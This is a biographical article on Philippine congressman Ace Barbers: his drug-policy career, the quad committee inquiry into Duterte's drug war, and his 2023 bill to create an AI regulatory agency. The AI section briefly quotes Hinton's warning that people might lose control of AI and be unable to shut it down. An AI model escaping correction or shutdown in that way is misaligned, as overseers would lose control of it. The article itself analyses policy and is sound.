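# Robert Ace Barbers: Philippine congressman and author of a 2023 artificial intelligence bill

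## Education, family and first offices, to 2016

Robert Ace Barbers, usually called Ace, is a Filipino politician who served six terms in the House of Representatives for the second district of Surigao del Norte, a province in northeastern Mindanao, and one term as the province's governor. In March 2023 he filed House Bill 7396, which would have set up a national authority to promote and regulate artificial intelligence. He had entered the House a quarter of a century earlier and devoted far more of his career to combating illegal drugs than to technology.

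### How the Philippine Congress works

The Congress has two chambers. Voters nationwide elect the 24 senators. Most House seats belong to districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and party-list organisations fill the rest. When the 17th Congress convened in July 2016, it had 238 district representatives and 59 from party lists, according to the news site Rappler (2016). House members serve three-year terms, and the constitution allows at most three in a row. Barbers reached that limit twice, in 2007 and 2025.

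Barbers served his first three terms in the 11th, 12th and 13th Congresses, each of which lasted three years. The House refers each new bill to a committee, and the bill goes no further unless the committee reports it out. Committees often merge several bills on one subject into a single substitute. Members debate and amend that text on second reading and vote on it on third reading. The Senate passes its own version, a conference committee from both chambers reconciles the two, and the president signs or vetoes the result.

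A bill lapses if it has not finished this process when a Congress ends. A member who still wants it has to file it again in the next Congress, under a new number, and start from the beginning.

### Education and family

Barbers, born in Manila on 31 May 1969, studied political science at De La Salle University from 1987 to 1990 and later took a master's degree in public administration at the University of the Philippines. Biographical summaries date the master's to 2000–2003, but Diaz (2005), in *Escudero*, reports that he gave up a committee post in April 2005 to make time for postgraduate study at the same university. He may have gone back for further study, or the dates in the summaries may be wrong.

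Barbers came from a political family. His father, Robert Z. Barbers, spent 27 years as a policeman, and his arrests made him famous enough to inspire a feature film. According to the Senate of the Philippines' official biography, *Robert Z. Barbers*, he won the second-district congressional seat in 1992 and was re-elected unopposed at the next election. In 1996, President Fidel Ramos made him secretary of the interior and local government, a post that supervised the national police. The elder Barbers came fifth in the 1998 Senate race and later chaired the Senate committee on public order and illegal drugs. His son won his old district seat in the same election and took office at 29.

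Two brothers also held office. Robert Lyndon Barbers was governor of Surigao del Norte from 2001 to 2007 and won the post again in 2022. Robert Dean Barbers was a city councillor in Makati, Metro Manila, and later ran the Philippine Tourism Authority.

The family's main local rivals are the Matugases. The two clans formed an alliance for the 1995 elections and fell out in 1998, according to Rappler. Every governor of the province between 1992 and 2025 came from one of the two families, so most of Ace Barbers's election wins and losses before 2016 were also part of this rivalry.

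### Three terms in the House, 1998 to 2007

Barbers entered the House as a member of Lakas, the party of former president Ramos. He first drew national notice as one of the "Spice Boys", a group of congressmen who called for President Joseph Estrada's impeachment, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Political rift may be behind Barbers-Pichay spat* (2016). Vice President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo replaced Estrada in January 2001, and Lakas became the ruling party.

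Biographies credit Barbers with one major law from these years, the Comprehensive Dangerous Drugs Act of 2002, which replaced the 1972 drugs law and created the Philippine Drug Enforcement Agency. They usually say that he and his father wrote it together, but the official record confirms only his father's part.

Senator Barbers was the principal author and sponsor of the Senate version, as The Philippine Star's *Senate passes amendments to Dangerous Drugs Act* (2002) reported when the bill cleared second reading. That version punished possession of 99 grams of methamphetamine, known locally as shabu, with life imprisonment to death. The death penalty had previously required 200 grams. The bill also made rehabilitation mandatory for people arrested for possession for the first time, if the amount was below the capital threshold. The minority leader, Aquilino Pimentel Jr., withdrew his amendment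 to remove the death penalty, and Senator Barbers conceded that pressing it would have delayed passage.

Ace Barbers's own contribution is harder to trace, but he had worked on the subject by 1999. The Senate of the Philippines' *House Bill No. 6867* (1999) lists him as principal author of a proposal to require police officers and other officials to testify as prosecution witnesses in drugs cases, and to penalize those who failed to. The House referred it to the justice committee in March 1999 and later merged it into a larger measure, House Bill 12305.

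The House passed a drugs bill in the 11th Congress, but it died in the Senate. The impeachment proceedings, which the Spice Boys had demanded, left the Senate too little time to pass it, according to the abstract in Senate of the Philippines' *House Bill No. 2092* (2001), one of the bills that members filed to try again.

In the 12th Congress, three House committees merged 23 bills into House Bill 4433. The final statute, the Congress of the Philippines' *Comprehensive Dangerous Drugs Act of 2002* (2002), lists that bill and Senate Bill 1858 at its head. The legislative history in the Senate of the Philippines' *House Bill No. 4433* (2002) lists 37 co-authors and gives the principal author as Juan Miguel Zubiri, whom the Manila Bulletin describes as a fellow Spice Boy. It does not list Barbers as a co-author, a floor sponsor or a member who questioned the sponsors.

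The surname Barbers appears once among the 21 House members of the conference committee, which settled the final wording. This is almost certainly Ace Barbers, since his father, the senator, sat in the other chamber. The House had passed its version on 13 March 2002 by 119 votes to 2. Both chambers approved the conference text at the end of May, and Arroyo signed it on 7 June. An earlier bill of his could be among the 23 that the committees merged, since the history lists them only by number, but the existing record does not support calling him an author of the law.

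His other important post was chair of the House accounts committee, which controls the chamber's own finances. He held it from the 12th Congress until April 2005, when he resigned by letter to Speaker Jose de Venecia Jr., citing his studies. Diaz placed the resignation in the context of a longer move away from the Arroyo camp. His father, Senator Barbers, had lost his seat in the 2004 election, and unnamed sources told Diaz that the family thought the ruling party had given him too little help in the campaign and the election protest that followed. The younger Barbers had since turned down an offer to be the majority's spokesman and had voted with the opposition against Arroyo's proposal to raise the value-added tax from 10 to 12 percent. Francis Escudero, the minority leader, said publicly that Barbers would be welcome to join the opposition.

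Barbers broke with Arroyo later that year, when he signed an impeachment complaint against her. The complaint failed. According to Rappler, Prospero Pichay Jr., an Arroyo ally from neighbouring Surigao del Sur, wanted Lakas to expel Barbers for signing it. Barbers's father died that December.

### Governor, and two defeats

The term limit barred Barbers from a fourth consecutive House term in 2007, so he ran for governor while his brother Lyndon, the outgoing governor, ran for the House seat. Ace won, but Lyndon lost to Guillermo Romarate Jr.

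Pichay, then the Lakas chairman for the region, told a radio interviewer in 2016 that he had put up the candidates against the brothers because of the impeachment signature. Barbers denied that Pichay had that influence in Surigao del Norte and said Pichay controlled none of those candidates. The signature and the expulsion threat are matters of record. The Inquirer printed both men's accounts of the candidates, but neither man is disinterested, because they had nearly come to blows in a committee room the day before the interview.

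Barbers governed Surigao del Norte from June 2007 to June 2010. One 2016 news report mistakenly calls him a former governor of Surigao del Sur, which is Pichay's province.

Sources also disagree about when he joined the Nacionalista Party, with some giving 2009 and others 2013. A Senate of the Philippines press release, *Gov. Barbers Lead NP Oathtakers in Surigao*, dated 6 October 2009, shows that it was 2009. The party's president, Senator Manny Villar, swore in Governor Barbers at the provincial sports complex, along with around 200 local leaders, including six mayors. The party put the crowd at more than 25,000.

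In May 2010 Barbers lost the governorship to Sol Matugas, a retired regional director of the education department. Lyndon lost the race for mayor of Surigao City to Ernesto Matugas, and Dean lost a House race in Makati. For the first time since 1998, no member of the Barbers family held a major office in the province.

Barbers ran and lost again in 2013, but reports differ on which office he sought. MindaNews, a Mindanao news service, reported that August that he had run for governor. The Inquirer reported that he lost the House race to Romarate, and that his brother Lyndon lost the governor's race to Sol Matugas. The Inquirer's version is more likely because it accounts for both brothers, whom a reporter could easily have confused.

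Romarate reached his own three-term limit in 2016, and Barbers won the seat that year. Barbers had already served nine years in the House, although some accounts describe the 2016 election as his first to that chamber.

### The pork barrel audit

Three months after the 2013 defeat, an audit report put Barbers's name back in the news. The report covered the Priority Development Assistance Fund, a form of what Filipinos call pork barrel. The fund gave each legislator an annual sum, 70 million pesos for a House member, to direct to projects of their choice, until the Supreme Court struck it down in November 2013. On 16 August 2013 the Commission on Audit, the state auditor, released its special report on how government agencies had handled the fund from 2007 to 2009. Human Rights Promotions' *COA Special Audits Office Report No. 2012-03* (2013) reproduces the official notice. Rappler reported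 that the auditors traced at least 6.156 billion pesos from 12 senators and 180 representatives to 82 questionable non-governmental organisations. Much of the public anger focused on the businesswoman Janet Lim Napoles, the alleged organiser of the scheme, whose organisations received about a third of the suspect money.

The sums under Barbers's name were small by comparison. MindaNews' *Dubious NGOs got P45-M from pork barrel of Surigao pols* (2013) puts them at some 25 million pesos, of which 23.4 million went to a body called Asia World Sanctuary and Development, Inc. The government released the money in 2007 for "trainings". When auditors checked, nobody had accounted for the spending. They doubted that the organisation existed, because it had changed its name twice and its address was a residential unit that its president owned and was offering for rent. They could not find three of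 its suppliers. Lists of beneficiaries did not say what people had received, and some of those listed had not signed. The organisation handed over some papers for the projects under Barbers's name but admitted that they had deficiencies. It said that a flood had damaged the documents for the release of the funds.

Barbers disputed all of it. He told MindaNews that he had never passed his allocation to such organisations and had spent it on roads and other infrastructure. He also pointed out that he left Congress in June 2007, and argued that he could not have received any allocation as he left because Arroyo had already stopped his funds over the impeachment.

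The dates do not rule out the charge. The audit covered all of 2007, and Barbers was still a congressman for the first half of that year. MindaNews gives only the year of the release, so the money could have gone out before he left office. The claim that Arroyo had stopped his allocation would answer the charge if budget records confirmed it.

Those records could contain errors. Another Inquirer report, *‘Way Kurat’ is right; DBM wrong on P3B pork barrel*, describes how the budget department entered a different congressman's 500,000-peso project under the same release number as a 3-billion-peso public works item, which made him look like the biggest overspender in the audit. The department admitted that mistake but made no such admission about the entries for Barbers.

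MindaNews reports audit findings about a doubtful organisation and missing paperwork, but none that Barbers took any of the money. An audit finding is not a criminal charge, and there is no sign that a charge followed in the next three years. After the 2016 elections, Rappler (2016) checked the more than 100 legislators named in the audit and found that 48 of them, including Barbers, had just won office. It identified five winners with matters pending before the Ombudsman, the official who prosecutes corruption cases, and Barbers was not among them. A follow-up in July 2016, as he returned to the House, also mentioned no proceedings against him.

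## Return to the House, the drugs committee and the Duterte inquiries, 2016 to 2026

### Elections and committee posts

Barbers won back the second-district seat in May 2016 with 114,051 votes to 72,682 for Mary Ann Lucille Sering, a former vice chair of the government's Climate Change Commission. Voters re-elected him in 2019 and again in 2022, when he beat Surigao City councillor Lolong Larong by 162,489 votes to 64,592, a margin of 43 percentage points.

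Party labels were a poor guide to these contests. Sering ran in the neighbouring first district in 2022 for Barbers's own party, the Nacionalista Party. Larong stood for PDP–Laban, the party of President Rodrigo Duterte, whom Barbers supported. Barbers won his third consecutive term in 2022, so the term limit required him to leave the House on 30 June 2025. His wife, Bernadette, succeeded him.

His quarrel with Prospero Pichay resumed within months of his return. In October 2016 Pichay filed an ethics complaint accusing Barbers of disorderly behaviour in their committee-room confrontation, and in November Barbers filed one accusing Pichay of theft and graft over alleged illegal mining by Pichay's company. There is no sign that the House disciplined either man.

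Barbers became chair of the Committee on Dangerous Drugs on 25 July 2016 and kept the post for nine years. The committee handles bills on the making, trafficking and use of illegal drugs, the chemicals used to make them, and the treatment of people dependent on drugs. In the 17th Congress he chaired it under Speaker Pantaleon Alvarez and then under Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, whom he had tried to impeach in 2005, when she was president.

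The House re-elected him as chair of the dangerous drugs committee in the 18th Congress, when the speaker was Alan Peter Cayetano, a fellow Nacionalista. According to Malaya's *Barbers re-elected chair of dangerous drugs panel*, he promised that the panel would support Duterte's war on drugs. He kept the post throughout the 19th Congress, and from August 2024 he also led the quad committee, which investigated that war.

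He also sat on other committees, including Creative Industries. Available accounts of his career do not list him as a member of the committees for science and technology or for information and communications technology, the two closest to the subject of his AI bill.

### Drug bills and constitutional change

One of Barbers's first bills in the 18th Congress was House Bill 73, a "Magna Carta" of benefits for staff of the Philippine Drug Enforcement Agency. It is unrelated to the AI bill that carried the same number six years later. The bill proposed better pay and health benefits, training and a defined career path for agents. Lesmoras reports in *Barbers files Magna Carta of benefits for PDEA* that Barbers argued the drug war had made their work more dangerous while the state neglected their welfare. He also hoped that better terms would attract recruits. The bill had been filed before, and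 it does not appear to have become law.

He also wanted to restore the death penalty for drug offences, after the Philippines had abolished capital punishment in 2006. The House passed a bill to do this in March 2017, but the Senate did not. Barbers had filed another such bill by the time he became committee chair again in 2019, but it did not become law either.

A less contentious proposal would have put a system for detecting contraband in every prison and jail. Barbers pressed for its quick passage, and the House approved it on third reading with 208 votes in favour, the Manila Bulletin reported. It also appears not to have become law.

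The larger task of his chairmanship was to amend the 2002 drugs law. In July 2024 he said his panel was still working on the law's flaws and loopholes, particularly those that helped the drug trade's protectors and financiers. That December he said about four proposals were pending and asked President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s administration to prioritize them, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Barbers amendments to 22-year-old illegal drug law* (2024). By then he had chaired the committee for more than eight years and had six months left in office.

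Outside drugs policy, Barbers's most persistent cause was constitutional change, which he had supported since the Arroyo years. By 2023 he was emphasising changes to the economic provisions, which restrict foreign ownership of land and some industries. None of the three Congresses in which he served after 2016 produced an amendment.

### From supporter to critic of the drug war

Barbers returned to the House on the same day in 2016 that Duterte became president. Duterte's campaign against drugs left thousands of people dead, many of them poor men shot as suspects by police or unidentified gunmen. Police recorded 7,640 deaths in anti-drug operations by the end of his presidency in June 2022. Human rights groups estimate about 30,000 killings in all.

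Barbers supported the campaign and the Duterte family. In April 2019 his local party, Abante Surigao, allied itself with Hugpong ng Pagbabago, the party of the president's daughter, Sara Duterte, then mayor of Davao City. He endorsed her for vice president in 2022. In February 2023 he gave his "full and unequivocal" support to House Resolution 780, which declared the chamber's defence of Rodrigo Duterte against any prosecution by the International Criminal Court (ICC), according to VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2023). Twenty days before the resolution, the court's judges had allowed its prosecutor to resume investigating the killings.

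His public emphasis began to change that October. Marcos and Sara Duterte had run together in 2022, but their alliance was breaking down, and former president Rodrigo Duterte had just attacked the House. Barbers responded by praising Marcos's "bloodless" campaign against drugs. VERA Files, a fact-checking organisation, rated the word misleading. The Dahas Project at the University of the Philippines, which uses news reports to count deaths, had recorded 438 drug-related killings between July 2022 and mid-October 2023. State agents were the alleged assailants in 195 of them. The Philippine Drug Enforcement Agency did report a fall in deaths in its own operations, from 40 in 2020–2021 to 19 between July 2022 and September 2023.

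By July 2024, a few weeks before the quad committee began its work, Barbers was criticising Duterte's record directly. In the Manila Bulletin's *Barbers gives his honest take on Duterte drug war* (2024), he described the earlier campaign as a blind strike that had orphaned many families, whose relatives never faced the law or a court.

The first accusation of opportunism came almost at once, from Senator Ronald dela Rosa, who had run the drug war as Duterte's first national police chief. On 16 August he complained that House members who once celebrated the campaign had become its critics. He called them opportunistic and unprincipled, according to the Manila Bulletin's *'Opportunistic, Unprincipled': Bato hurt at lawmakers who changed their support on Duterte's* (2024). He named nobody, but the Inquirer's *Bato lashes back at drug war supporters-turned-critics* listed Barbers among those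 who had kept silent about alleged abuses while Duterte was in power.

Barbers replied that his position was "steadfast and consistent". He said he had always praised officers who did their job well and had been the first to condemn wrongdoing, such as that of the "ninja cops", police who steal and resell seized drugs. The Manila Bulletin published his reply in *House quad-comm leaders stand by convictions amid implication of Duterte kin*.

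On 4 October, columnist Jake Maderazo alleged in the Inquirer's *Ace Barbers Abandons Dutertes for Cabinet Post* that Barbers had turned on the Dutertes because he wanted to be secretary of the interior and local government, his father's old post, once his House term ended. Maderazo described how close the families had been. The Barbers brothers had invited Sara Duterte to Surigao City as guest of honour in May 2023. That July, while his brother Lyndon was governor, Ace Barbers had secured rent-free space for a satellite office of the vice president in a building owned by the provincial government.

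Barbers called the allegation "stupid". He told the Daily Tribune that condemning the killings did not mean abandoning the fight against drugs, and that he had never said Duterte was guilty (*Barbers denies shifting stance on drug war for political ambition*, 2024). Three days later he told a radio interviewer that he did not deny his past support for Duterte and had been among the first to applaud (Antalan, *House Quad panel chair admits supporting Duterte during his term*, 2024).

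Barbers supported Resolution 780, which defended Duterte against the ICC's investigation of unlawful killings in the drug campaign. That support is hard to reconcile with opposing the killings, though a politician can consistently oppose them and still support the campaign. Eighteen months later, Barbers was leading an investigation of his own.

The evidence about his motive is much weaker. Maderazo relied on unnamed insiders and analysts and conceded that Barbers had not confirmed any interest in the post. Jonvic Remulla became interior secretary that same month, according to VERA Files' *FACT CHECK*. The Inquirer's *Yearender* describes a similar reversal across Congress, where Duterte's large majority had openly praised or tacitly approved the drug war.

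### The quad committee

The House formed the quad committee in August 2024 from four panels whose inquiries overlapped. Barbers chaired the Dangerous Drugs panel and the quad committee as a whole. Bienvenido Abante Jr. chaired Human Rights, Dan Fernandez chaired Public Order and Safety, and Joseph Stephen Paduano chaired Public Accounts, according to Daily Tribune's *Election losses leave QuadComm leaderless* (2025).

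The committee's members wanted to know whether the same people organised and protected offshore gambling, drug smuggling, money laundering and the drug-war killings. The gambling companies, known as Philippine offshore gaming operators (POGOs), ran online gambling from the Philippines for customers abroad. The committee held 15 hearings over ten months and questioned witnesses for more than 100 hours.

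It concluded that a Chinese criminal syndicate had worked in the gaming industry through layers of companies, nominee shareholders and corrupt Philippine officials, and had ties to major drug cases. Barbers traced the industry's growth to an executive order that Duterte issued in 2017. He said POGOs had become breeding grounds for human trafficking, cryptocurrency scams, torture and murder. At the final hearing, in June 2025, he said that the Chinese had "raped" the country with Filipino help. The Inquirer's *Quad comm* (2025) reported that Paduano cautioned that findings about individuals should not be held against Chinese people or Filipinos of Chinese descent.

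The most important testimony on the killings came from Royina Garma, a retired police colonel who had served in Davao City and later managed the state lottery agency. In an October 2024 affidavit, she said that Duterte had asked her in May 2016, after his election, to find someone who could apply the "Davao model" nationwide. According to Garma, the model had three kinds of payment: rewards for killing suspects, funding for planned operations, and reimbursement of expenses. She said the rewards ranged from 20,000 to 1 million pesos, depending on the target. Dela Rosa and Senator Christopher "Bong" Go, another close Duterte ally, denied her allegations.

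Duterte testified on 13 November. He accepted full legal responsibility for the consequences of the drug war but said he had not ordered police to kill innocent people. He also said that as mayor of Davao he had himself killed criminal policemen as an example to others, according to MindaNews' *Quad Comm recommends filing of charges against ex-PRRD, et al* (2024).

On 18 December 2024, Barbers presented a 43-page progress report, which the House adopted the same day. The committee recommended charges of crimes against humanity under Republic Act 9851, a 2009 law that lets Philippine courts try such crimes. The people it named included Duterte, Dela Rosa, Go, the former police chiefs Oscar Albayalde and Debold Sinas, Garma, and another former colonel, Edilberto Leonardo.

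Go and Dela Rosa called the recommendations baseless and said they were meant to demolish Duterte and his allies. Other officials named in the report dismissed the evidence as hearsay. Barbers answered in ABS-CBN's *Barbers denies quad comm partial findings politically motivated* (2024) that the evidence came from witnesses and documents, not from committee members. He agreed that a case needed credible witnesses and more than hearsay, and said this was why the committee wanted further investigation. He added that the committee was not a court and was not declaring anyone guilty.

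Barbers was less restrained six months later, at the final hearing, when he said that the findings were "not mere allegations" and that the testimony confirmed both a system of rewards and a systematic pattern of abuse. Sworn testimony and official records gave the committee a good basis for asking prosecutors to act. But its hearings were not a trial, and Barbers claimed more certainty than a recommendation to investigate could support.

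The House adopted the final report on 10 June 2025. The committee repeated the December recommendations. It also recommended murder charges against Duterte, Garma, Leonardo and two other men over the deaths of three Chinese inmates at the Davao Prison and Penal Farm in August 2016, according to the Manila Bulletin's *House doubles down on quad-comm's recommendation to file criminal raps vs Duterte* (2025). The committee proposed changes to the laws on bank secrecy and money laundering, an independent internal affairs service for the police, new rules on deaths in custody, and reparations for victims' families.

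By then the ICC case had overtaken the domestic recommendations. Police arrested Duterte on the court's warrant on 11 March 2025. In October 2024, Barbers had said the committee would not give its findings to the court. After the arrest, he said the country's healing had to begin with recognising past mistakes and giving victims justice, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Quad-comm chairman Barbers reflects on Duterte's arrest*.

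The inquiry also produced several bills to classify extrajudicial killing as a heinous crime, ban POGOs, let the state seize land that foreigners had acquired illegally, cancel fraudulent birth certificates, and punish conspiracy to commit espionage. The POGO ban became law in October 2025, after Barbers had left the House, when Marcos signed the Anti-POGO Act. Marcos had already ordered the industry to close by the end of 2024.

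#### The figures on killings under Marcos

Barbers made a significant error at the hearing of 7 November 2024 while contrasting Duterte's record with Marcos's. He said that legitimate police operations had killed only 73 people between July 2022 and the end of 2023, and his slide cited VERA Files as the source. VERA Files replied in *FACT CHECK* (2024) that its article contained no such total, and that the Dahas Project had counted 506 drug-related killings in those 18 months.

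The 506 deaths include killings by people outside the state, whereas Barbers was speaking of police operations. A fairer comparison is with the 218 deaths that Dahas attributed to state agents, which is still three times his figure. The correction, which includes no reply from Barbers, came a year after VERA Files had challenged his description of the same campaign as bloodless.

Barbers was a target of false claims during the inquiry. In November 2024 the Philippine Drug Enforcement Agency's regional office denounced a fabricated story linking him to a drug syndicate. In December an anonymous account posted a spliced video that falsely showed him admitting to being a drug lord.

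### Spokesperson in the impeachment of Sara Duterte

In October 2024 Barbers denied that the quad committee was pursuing the vice president. The Manila Bulletin's *Barbers denies claim that quad-comm is targeting VP Duterte* (2024) noted that the House Committee on Good Government and Public Accountability was handling the dispute over her confidential funds, which are exempt from ordinary disclosure rules. Maderazo's column had not clearly distinguished the two inquiries. The quad committee's final report nevertheless eventually recommended a deeper investigation of bank accounts that she and her father allegedly held together. Former senator Antonio Trillanes IV had testified that the accounts received money from a financier with links to drugs.

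Barbers returned to the House complex in September 2025 as a spokesperson, a role separate from that of the chamber's official spokesperson, Princess Abante, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Guess who's back?* (2025). He had spoken for the Nacionalista Party since 2012.

Barbers also publicly sided with the administration before he joined the impeachment team. In early June 2026 he called a hearing of the Senate's Blue Ribbon committee, which investigates official wrongdoing, an "illegal assembly" that aimed to destabilise the Marcos government. He argued that those who held the hearing had no authority to do so because the committee's leadership had already passed to Senator Erwin Tulfo, and he urged the authorities to investigate and file charges. The Manila Bulletin's *'Illegal, seditious': Barbers asks authorities to look into June 4 Blue Ribbon* (2026) reported his remarks.

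On 29 June 2026, the House prosecutors named Barbers legal spokesperson and impeachment adviser and introduced four private lawyers who were joining the case. The House said his legislative experience would help explain the process to the public, according to Divina (2026), in *House Prosecution panel adds four private lawyers to VP Duterte impeachment team*. He joined at least three other spokespersons in presenting the case outside the courtroom. The panel had introduced one of them, the lawyer Benjamin Tolosa Jr., the week before, and two serving House members, Zia Alonto Adiong and Renee Co, were already speaking for it, according to UNTV's *House prosecution panel introduces Atty. Tolosa as its legal spox* (2026).

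The House brings impeachment charges and the Senate tries them. Conviction requires the votes of two-thirds of all senators. Sara Duterte faced four articles of impeachment. The first alleges that she misused 612.5 million pesos in confidential funds from her office and the education department, which she used to head.

On 4 September, Barbers announced that the prosecutors would not call three more witnesses on that article because, he said, earlier testimony had established misuse, misappropriation and irregular accounting. He pointed to statements by two disbursing officers that the money had gone to two military officers on the vice president's security staff. Neither military officer worked for her office or the department, and Barbers argued that this alone showed violations (Lalu, 2026, *Impeachment prosecutors*). The defence contested the prosecution's assessment.

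The vice president testified in her own defence on 4 December. The next day, Barbers praised her bravery and candour in appearing but said her testimony had strengthened the prosecution's case (Villamente, 2026, *Barbers*). He also praised the presiding officer, Senator Francis Escudero, his former House colleague. The defence had finished presenting its witnesses, and the impeachment court had scheduled its vote for 17 December 2026.

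## The 2023 AI bill: what it says and how Barbers argued for it

Barbers filed House Bill 7396 on 1 March 2023, when the chatbot ChatGPT was newly famous and he chaired the Committee on Dangerous Drugs. He campaigned for the bill with largely the same arguments in March 2023, July 2023 and October 2024, and again in 2025 as he was leaving the House.

### Barbers's case for an AI agency

In March he called for a "superbody" to lead the development and use of AI in the country. He expected AI to raise productivity, improve public services and speed up economic growth, and he wanted Filipinos to gain those benefits in an orderly way, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Barbers bats for creation of AI agency* (2023). The new agency, AIDA, would write a national strategy to support research, help AI businesses grow and train workers. It would also be a "watchdog" against people who used the technology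 for crime. Barbers said in Filipino that criminals had used Facebook and Instagram for financial scams, drug trafficking and extortion as the platforms spread, and that some people would surely misuse AI too, according to Journal News' *'Superbody' to promote AI in PH proposed*.

He returned to the subject in July 2023, after the University of the Philippines (UP) released ten draft principles for using AI responsibly. This time he asked for a government body to act as a "guardrail". Andrade (2023) reported in *Lawmaker seeks to regulate use of AI technologies* that Barbers called the matter urgent because the United States, Britain, the European Union and some Southeast Asian countries were rushing to draft rules.

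By October 2024 Barbers was also leading the quad committee. *'Superbody' eyed to handle AI technology concerns in Philippines* (Porcalla, 2024) quotes him as saying, "We Filipinos need to embrace AI because we cannot avoid it." He asked the House to take up his bill and pointed out that the science department, the education department and the University of the Philippines were each writing their own AI policies. *Lawmaker seeks AI 'super regulator'* (Andrade, 2024) quotes him as saying that no national agency was handling AI "in a strategic and/or systematic manner".

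That last argument was his best, and it has held up. *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, a 2026 Inquirer article, lists at least six government bodies with AI programmes or policies, but no law or executive order that puts one of them in charge. His appeal to foreign examples was looser, since he said that almost every country was already making AI policies or laws but named only rich economies.

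### The risks he named, and the one he only quoted

Barbers raised crime more often than any other risk. In July 2023 he spoke of "bandits or terrorist groups", and in 2025, as he was leaving the House, he added foreign propagandists and lobbyists, according to *Barbers pushes for AI-regulating gov’t agency* (2025). He also said the bill would protect personal data and prevent discrimination and bias. He said AI would greatly affect education, business and the economy, and that the country should not fall behind, but he did not describe a particular harm to schools or firms.

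Barbers said he had received reports that AI could affect workers in outsourcing, including more than 528,000 call-centre employees, as well as those in finance, health care, transport and retail. The bill mainly proposes training in response.

Barbers seems to have raised catastrophic risk only once, in the Manila Bulletin's *PH shouldn't get left behind in efforts to check AI*, from July 2023. He cited news reports that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google, had warned that AI "could kill humans" and that people might be unable to prevent it. Hinton's warning was about loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer correct or shut down. Barbers did not say whether he agreed. In the same article, he concluded that the country needed a watchdog against criminals and terrorists, which would address people misusing AI that otherwise follows their instructions.

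The bill has no provision aimed at loss of control either. AIDA could address this through its general power over standards, but no clause would require the agency to test for dangerous capabilities or let it order a developer to shut down a system.

### Definitions

This account of the clauses follows House Bill 73, the version that Bernadette Barbers refiled in June 2025, not the original 2023 text. Policy Observatory's *An Act Promoting the Development and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the refiled bill in full. The two versions appear to be very close. The definition of AI matches the one that the lawyer Elaisha Nelle Espinosa quoted from the 2023 bill in the Manila Times column *AI regulation underway in Congress*, and AIDA's mandate matches the wording in Andrade's July 2023 report. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Artificial Intelligence Development and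 Regulation Act of the Philippines (HB7396)*, an entry in a database of technology laws, confirms that the original contained a licensing requirement. None of these sources quotes the 2023 bill's list of board members or its penalties clause, so those could have changed.

Section 4 defines AI as the ability of machines, programs or software "designed to perform tasks that simulate human intelligence", such as learning, problem-solving and perception. An AI system is any computer system or application that uses AI techniques to perform a task or make a decision. An AI developer is anyone who designs, develops, tests or deploys an AI system. An AI user is anyone who uses AI systems or benefits from them, including private individuals.

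These definitions are broad, and the bill does not narrow them by size or risk. A student testing a chess program and a bank scoring loan applicants would both count as AI developers. Section 4 also defines "access", "alteration" and "critical infrastructure", terms from computer security that the bill never uses again. It does not define "deployer", although deployers would have to register.

Emerson Bañez, an assistant professor of law, discussed the AI bills then before the House, including House Bill 7396, in UP College of Law's *AI has transformed from an interesting tech toy*. He thought such bills might have incomplete or overly broad definitions, and he blamed industry hype and a confused literature more than Congress. He directed his detailed criticism at a different bill, which defined AI as machines programmed to think like humans. He objected that modern systems get their human-like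 behaviour from huge amounts of human-made training data as well as from their programming. The Barbers definition is open to the same objection, since it also depends on what a program is "designed" to imitate.

### AIDA and its board

AIDA would come under the administrative supervision of the Office of the President. A board of trustees would govern it and meet weekly, or as often as necessary. The board would have five permanent members:

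- the executive director of the science department's Information and Communications Technology Office (DOST-ICTO), as chair
- the head of the industry development bureau in the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), as vice-chair
- the head of the National Computer Center
- one expert from the private sector
- one expert from academia

The heads or deputies of seven other bodies would sit on the board ex officio. Four of these bodies work in security or law enforcement: the National Intelligence Coordinating Agency, the armed forces' Cyber Command, the police Anti-Cybercrime Group and the justice department's Office of Cybercrime. The other three are the privacy, telecommunications and securities regulators. The board could add "other offices" as necessary, but the bill reserves no seat for the departments of education, labour or health. This membership fits Barbers's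 emphasis on crime better than his remarks about schools and call-centre jobs.

The president would appoint an executive director and two deputies on the board's recommendation. Each would need at least seven years' experience in information technology, including recent work on AI.

Two of AIDA's five permanent seats are assigned to the heads of offices that no longer exist. In May 2016 President Benigno Aquino III signed the Congress of the Philippines' *Department of Information and Communications Technology Act of 2015* (2016), which created the DICT. Section 15 abolished the Information and Communications Technology Office and the National Computer Center and transferred their powers, staff and property to the new department. Nine years later, the refiled bill still named the head of one as AIDA's chair and the head of the other as a permanent member.

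*The 2016 Implementing Rules and Regulations of R.A. No. 10844* (2016) provides a partial answer. The rules, which information technology secretary Rodolfo Salalima and budget secretary Benjamin Diokno approved that October, give the DICT the abolished agencies' seats on councils, committees and similar bodies. It is doubtful that they cover a board Congress had not yet created. If they do, the DICT would hold three of the five permanent seats, and someone would still have to decide which DICT official should be chair.

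If it does not, the board could struggle to meet. A quorum is a majority of the five permanent members, so with two seats empty, all three remaining members would have to attend every meeting. A committee could fix this with a one-line amendment, so it is no reason to reject the idea of an AI agency. But it suggests that nobody checked the list of offices closely before refiling the bill.

The bill has smaller slips of the same kind. Section 7 refers to the guidelines of "the Council" and section 10 to a "regulatory authority or commission", but the bill creates only one body, AIDA. The drafters may have borrowed from other texts without making the names consistent.

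### Powers, promotion and penalties

Under Section 7, AIDA would write the national strategy, set legal and ethical standards, and investigate and penalise breaches. Developers and deployers would have to register with it and meet its licensing and certification requirements. AIDA would also set security standards for AI systems, make sure they comply with the Data Privacy Act of 2012, and create a way for people to complain. It would report regularly to the public on AI's effects, except where national security is involved.

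AIDA would also have to promote AI. Section 8 directs it to fund research, encourage partnerships between universities, companies and agencies, spread the use of AI in government and business, reward developers and users who behave ethically, and train Filipinos. Section 10 requires the government to fund all this but doesn't specify an amount.

The two jobs could conflict. If AIDA had spent two years persuading government hospitals to adopt a product, it would find it awkward to announce that the product was unsafe. It would also have to investigate companies whose research it had paid for. But combining the roles would let a country with few AI specialists put them in one place. The 2016 law gave the DICT a similar mix of industry promotion and consumer protection, but left the privacy and telecommunications regulators as attached agencies with their own charters. The AI bill has no such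 separation.

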